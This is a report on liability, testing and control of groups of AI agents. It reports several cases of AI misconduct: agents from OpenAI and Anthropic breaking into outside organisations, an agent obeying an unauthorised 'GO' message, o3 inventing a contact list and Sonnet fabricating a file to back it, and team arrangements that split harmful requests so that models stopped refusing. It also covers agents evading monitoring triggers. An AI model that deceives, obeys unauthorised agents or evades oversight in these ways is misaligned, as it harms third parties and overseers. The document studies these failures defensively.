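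The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after agents from both companies broke into outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office reportedly found insufficient. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover internal tests because it exempts research. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident, though companies might not have to report future ones.

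The Office can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack ended.

These disputes are easy in one respect, because one company ran all the agents. OpenAI can't blame another developer's agents, and AB 316 prevents it from blaming its own in a civil claim for harm. If half the agents had belonged to a rival, each company could have argued the other's agents found the stolen logins or led the attack.

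### Proposals for new rules

Under strict liability for deployers, whoever deploys an agent would have to pay for the harm it causes, even if they weren't careless. Victims would have less to prove, and companies would have a reason not to use agents they can't control. However, a deployer often can't inspect or change the model inside its agent, and the rule doesn't settle which of several deployers should pay. Nora herself deployed one of the three agents. If the rule applied only to businesses, the bakery might have to pay even though its agent told the truth.

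Under liability by contribution, each company would pay only for its own part in the harm. This is fairer to companies like the bakery, which would no longer risk paying for others' mistakes. But a court would need to know how much each company contributed, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best method identified the agent at fault only about half the time. Nora would also lose 9,000 if the start-up went bankrupt. The EU directive is a sensible compromise because it lets the victim collect full compensation from one liable company, which can then seek repayment from the others under national law.

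Compulsory insurance would protect Nora against that bankruptcy, much as car insurance protects people injured by a driver without savings. Insurers might also insist on logs and safety tests. The main difficulty is that copies of one model can fail together. An insurer that covers 100,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a €10,000 claim in a year, expects to pay €1 million a year. But if a shared flaw made 5% of the agents cause such claims, the insurer would owe €50 million. Governments might have to cover such losses, as some already do for terrorism and floods.

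Legal personality would let a victim sue an agent, or a group of agents, as people now sue companies. The victim would then have a defendant even when nobody can identify the owners. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. The main objection is that owners could avoid liability by shifting it to an agent with no money. Lawmakers could require every agent to have a fund for paying victims, but compulsory insurance would provide the money without letting owners shift liability to the agent.

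## Testing groups of agents and reducing the risk

An insurer that covers 100,000 agents has to estimate how often they will cause harm together, and it can learn little about that from a safety test of one agent. Suppose a parcel-tracking service goes down in any minute that it receives more than 2,000 requests. A shopping agent normally checks the service once a minute, but if it gets no answer, it tries three times a minute until it does.

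A single agent would pass any reasonable test, even with the service switched off, because its three retries a minute do no harm. A thousand agents also cause no trouble on an ordinary day, when they send 1,000 requests a minute in total. But if the service fails briefly for an unrelated reason, they all start retrying, and their 3,000 requests a minute keep it down until somebody steps in. A test would miss this problem if it used only 600 agents, because the service could recover under 1,800 retries a minute, or if it used 1,000 agents but the service never failed during the test.

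### How to test a group

1. List the agents and their principals. A company that built its help desk for human customers may already be dealing with those customers' agents.
2. Map every shared medium, including places that nobody meant for communication, such as the package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.
3. Define the harm at the level of the group. "The service is down for more than five minutes" is better than "an agent misbehaves", because every parcel agent behaves as its developer intended.
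4. Choose single-agent baselines.
5. Vary the number of agents, the mix of models and the network of who can reach whom. Introduce faults too, such as outages and corrupted messages.
6. Repeat each run, because the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes.

*SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, supports the third step. It says that security depends partly on checking the effect on the whole system.

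One useful baseline is the same number of agents with the links between them cut. If the connected group does harm $H$ and the isolated agents do harm $H_0$ in total, then

$$I = H - H_0$$

estimates the harm that their interaction adds. In the parcel example, the tester would give each agent its own copy of the service. Every copy would recover after the fault, so the whole of the long outage comes from interaction. Another baseline is a single agent with the group's entire budget and permissions. If it does as much harm as the group, ordinary single-agent safeguards are the place to start.

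Once a harm appears, the tester can look for its cause by changing one local rule at a time. *Agentic Microphysics* recommends generating group behaviour from explicit rules in this way, to find which conditions are enough to produce it and which changes suppress it. If the parcel agents waited twice as long after each failed attempt, the service would soon recover, showing that the retry rule was at fault.

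The number of runs a tester needs depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. If a group fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To cut that chance to about 5%, a tester needs 59 runs for a failure that occurs in 1 run in 20, and 299 runs for one that occurs in 1 in 100. A run with 1,000 agents counts as one observation of the group, because the agents influence one another.

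The number of test runs rises quickly. Four group sizes, three mixes of models and three networks make 36 combinations, and running each one 59 times takes 2,124 runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. In the parcel example, this approach could mislead a tester who recorded only passes and failures, but recording the load as well would show it reaching 90% of the limit with 600 agents.

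A company can't put other companies' agents in its sandbox without their cooperation. It can build substitutes, perhaps from copies of its own agent, but the results depend on how well it guesses the other agents' behavior. Joint tests are more realistic, and the operator of a marketplace could require them. Results also go out of date. A booking agent that works well alongside a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later.

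### The same model, alone and in a team

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with 12 kinds of team on web browsing, desktop computer use and coding. The teams differed in how the agents divided the work, who could talk to whom and how much of the history each agent could see. A malicious user asked for something harmful, and the researchers recorded whether the system refused, started the task or finished it.

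The table shows how often systems running on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, completed the harmful task.

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator directing one agent step by step | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator with two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
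| Four specialists working in sequence | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists all in contact | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Across the three settings, 27 of the 36 team results were worse than the single agent's. With two browser specialists, the rate was 3.8 times as high. Hagag and colleagues think this happened because the coordinator split a harmful request into ordinary clicks and page visits, and no specialist saw what these were for. The share of requests refused at the planning stage fell from 75% to 40%. When the browser specialists could all communicate and see the full goal, that share was 78%.

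The teams of browser specialists with a coordinator were also slightly better than the single agent at harmless tasks, completing 95–98% of them compared with 93%. A company that chose its arrangement based on performance would therefore have had no warning of the risk. It also could not rely on the same arrangement everywhere, because a coordinator was the riskiest way to connect four specialists in the browser but the least risky in the other two settings.

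Using newer models made more difference than any way of arranging the agents. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks however the researchers divided the work, and none of the coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the browser tasks, while Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists. On desktop tasks, however, even strong models did worse in some simple teams. Those results come from only 44 tasks, so 4.5% is two tasks and 9.1% is four.

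These experiments concern a single-actor threat, because a person asked for the harm. They are good evidence that a model's refusals may not carry over to a team, but they don't show how often teams cause harm that nobody wanted. They also left out hostile agents inside the team and dedicated safety monitors, and adding either could change the ranking.

### Three settings for control

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, starts from the question of who is in a position to act. It classifies deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them.

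| Setting | What binds the agents | Failures that become important | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A common owner | Misread messages, spreading errors, false agreement, leaked data | The owner |
| Several organisations with shared rules | A contract or a platform's terms | Bad-faith bargaining, collusion, exhausted resources, sudden collective moves | Each owner for its own agents, and whoever runs the platform |
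| Open environments | Voluntary standards at most | Fake identities, poisoned public tools, agents that copy themselves | Each owner for its own agents, while the rest needs collective action |

Failures carry over from one setting to the next, so an agent on the open internet can still misread a fellow agent's message. Each setting also makes it harder to trace what happened, authorise and oversee actions, and evaluate the system. The framework matches each failure with controls that prevent it, limit the damage or test whether the other controls work.

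A company whose agent operates in an open environment has two options. It can restrict the agent to a few harmless actions, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, and assume that anyone the agent meets may be hostile. Or it can give the agent more freedom and have it look for partners that meet common standards, but this depends on public registries and reputation systems that barely exist.

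The framework does not rank its controls or estimate how much each one reduces the risk, partly because data is scarce. Companies discover many failures internally and have little reason to publish them. The framework's industry interviews also found that few organisations deliberately connect agents across different business functions, which means many of the controls have had little use. The framework also leaves out dealings between consumers' personal agents and makes no policy recommendations.

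### Limits on channels and permissions

Reducing the links between agents slows contagion, because each affected agent can pass the behaviour to fewer others. Narrow permissions address a different mechanism, in which abilities that are harmless separately become harmful when combined.

A company can allow its agents to contact only approved services and give every sub-agent less authority than the agent that created it. It should also recheck permissions before each important action. In an example from the framework, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it signs a deal for more than $10,000.

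Restricting the form of messages can prevent misunderstandings. Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to complete a form, the booking agent would see a blank under "departure airport" and ask. Forms work less well between companies. An order for 18 units on 03-07-2026 could mean 18 bags on 7 March to the buyer and 18 crates on 3 July to the supplier.

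The browser experiments suggest a limit to this approach. Giving each specialist a single tool is good security practice, but the specialists also could no longer see the full goal, and they stopped refusing. A company could restrict an agent's tools and still tell it what the work is for, although in the coding tests, specialists that could see the full goal did no better than those working under a coordinator.

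Isolation also reduces the benefits of teamwork. When the four browser specialists in direct contact kept private histories, they completed 34 of 42 harmless tasks. With a shared history they completed 41, and the number of harmful tasks they completed rose only from seven to eight out of 100. In the coding tests, however, sharing history within a coordinated team raised harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8%.

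Shared information can also leak. The framework cites a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings were told not to reveal private information but did so about 40% of the time. One remedy is to let agents work with placeholders, such as "customer number", while ordinary software fills in the real values for recipients entitled to see them.

### Identities and logs

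Investigators can trace a harm only if they know which agent made each log entry and whom that agent acts for. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a cryptographic key that a registry ties to its owner's verified legal identity. The agents' actions would go into a log whose entries are chained together, so that nobody could alter an old entry unnoticed. When agents belong to different companies, each company can sign its own part of the record, which proves who made that part but not that it is true.

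Identities also protect systems that count agents' votes or recommendations. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. If a marketplace treated each agent's recommendation as independent, one owner could create hundreds of agents to recommend another of their agents. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack. A registry that tied agents to owners would let the marketplace count those recommendations as one.

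No such registry covers the open internet. The technical standards are ready, but no widely trusted body exists to issue the identities. The framework's closest comparison is Let's Encrypt, which solved a similar problem for secure web connections by giving websites free certificates. Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because a service that checked it last week may not find out that it is no longer valid. Identities that expire quickly would help, but they are awkward for agents that run for months.

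Tracing agents can reduce people's privacy. If a person's shopping, banking and medical agents all carry keys linked to the same legal name, anyone who collects the logs can reconstruct much of that person's life. Cryptography can limit this loss of privacy by letting an agent prove one fact, such as having enough money for a purchase, without revealing the account balance. The registry could also keep names secret until an investigator had a good reason to see them, though it would then be an attractive target for thieves.

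Better identities for agents help most with fraud, faked support and disputes over who should pay. They would have limited value against a bank run, in which every depositor's assistant is known and has broken no rule.

### Reputation and incentives

A reputation system records how an agent has treated others, which gives the agent's owner a reason to prevent bad behaviour. It works poorly if agents can start again under new names. An agent might also behave well in 50 small deals to win trust, then cheat in a large one. In simulations, language models that pass on gossip about other agents tend to give too much weight to praise. The framework found no working reputation system that solves both this bias towards praise and the problem of fake identities.

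A deposit puts more at stake than a good name. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, an agent would place money in escrow before taking on risky work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. If cheating gains an agent's owner $G$ and the overseer detects it with probability $q$, a deposit $S$ makes cheating unprofitable when

$$qS > G$$

The deposit has to exceed $500 to deter a $100 fraud that the overseer catches one time in five. If the overseer wrongly penalised 1% of honest agents, they would lose $5 a job on average, and small firms might not be able to afford the deposit.

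Deposits don't reduce harms to which every agent contributes innocently, but fees can. Tomašev and colleagues consider a database that agents are filling with redundant summaries, and suggest charging for each new entry according to how closely it resembles existing ones. An agent would pay a lot to add text that is 95% redundant and little to add something new. A tracking service could likewise charge more per request as its load rose, though this would reduce retries only if the agents took cost into account.

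Incentives could also slow the competition that favours less careful agents. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may cost more to run, but a trusted safety certificate would let the agent's owner charge more. In the used-car market, the certificate would only have to offset the 5% by which the less restrained agents gained each round. It is unclear whether customers would pay for it, since the harm from a less careful agent often falls on somebody else.

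### Diversity of models

Using several models is the natural defence against common-cause failure, but it helped only slightly in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues.

Mixing models from different companies does not reliably stop false beliefs from spreading between agents either. In mid-2025, agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would probably have helped more than adding a model from a third company.

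Mixed groups are also harder to predict. A group built on one model has one kind of pair to test, but a group with five models has 15, counting pairs of the same model. Updating one of the five changes five of those pairs. Having agents answer before they see one another's answers is an easier way to get some independence. This reduces conformity, but it can't remove a blind spot they all share.

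### Limits on spending and speed

Spending and speed limits can help with aggregation and runaway feedback even when no agent is at fault. They have to apply to the whole group, because a cap on each agent's requests doesn't limit the total when the number of agents grows. A company can also cap how many sub-agents run at once and give each one an expiry time. Without an expiry time, sub-agents may keep working after someone has shut down the agent that created them.

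Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic brakes with several stages. A sudden rise in transactions might first raise the fee for each one, then slow the busiest agents, and finally pause all non-essential activity. They want the exact triggers kept secret, because capable agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. However, this also prevents honest businesses from planning around the limits.

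The best evidence for halting groups of agents in an emergency comes from financial markets, where trading halts have a mixed but encouraging record. Halts are harder to apply to agents that work across many platforms, because no organisation has the authority to stop all the platforms at once, and an operator that ordered a halt might be liable for the interruption.

A delay between a decision and its effect gives people time to cancel a mistake, if somebody is checking the decisions. If 1,000 agents each asked for approval five times a day and each request took two minutes to check, a company would need about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. The company would do better to reserve human review for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Managers can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding known mistakes to the queue.

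### Training agents to distrust instructions

An agent that lacks permission for an action can ask another agent that has permission to do it. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy if it obeys without checking. Language models are prone to this mistake because developers mostly train them to serve one user, whose instructions they rarely need to check. The agent that obeyed the "GO" message in July 2026 made a similar mistake.

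A group can be vulnerable to a single bad member. The framework cites a study of debates between language models in which one persuasive hostile agent reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust instructions from sources without authority, but it has not shown how well this works in large groups. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are encouraging but indirect, since they concern harmful requests from a user.

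Agents that distrusted each other too much could not work together, because delegation means accepting instructions from another agent. If a request comes with a signed permission from the principal, an ordinary program can make part of the decision by checking the signature and the spending limit before the agent acts. The agent still has to judge whether an authorised request is sensible, and training is most useful for that judgement.

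### Markets built for agents

Tomašev and colleagues combine most of these measures in a proposal for special markets in which agents trade services. They organise the safeguards in four layers: the market's rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Each market's connections to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure would be controlled, and people would approve consequential actions before they took effect outside the market. Barriers between smaller markets inside it would prevent an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds sensitive data.

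The monitoring layer would also look for signs of patchwork AGI. If a cluster of agents suddenly became much more capable, the operator could isolate it or limit its resources. Tomašev and colleagues see groups as having an advantage over a single AGI, because controlling visible transactions may be easier than understanding the inside of one very capable model.

The border creates a "leakage problem". Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let harm out. A sealed market would be safe but nearly useless. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that how open the border should be may vary by sector, with agents for high-risk work passing tests in a sealed market before they enter an open one. Businesses would also need a reason to join, since ordinary websites already let agents trade without deposits or border checks.

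Nobody has yet built such a market at scale, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures need further development. Their layered defence works best if the layers fail for different reasons. AI overseers that run on the same model as the traders could miss the same frauds in every layer. The registry and the emergency brakes also concentrate power, so a company, a government or the agents themselves could do great damage by taking control of them.
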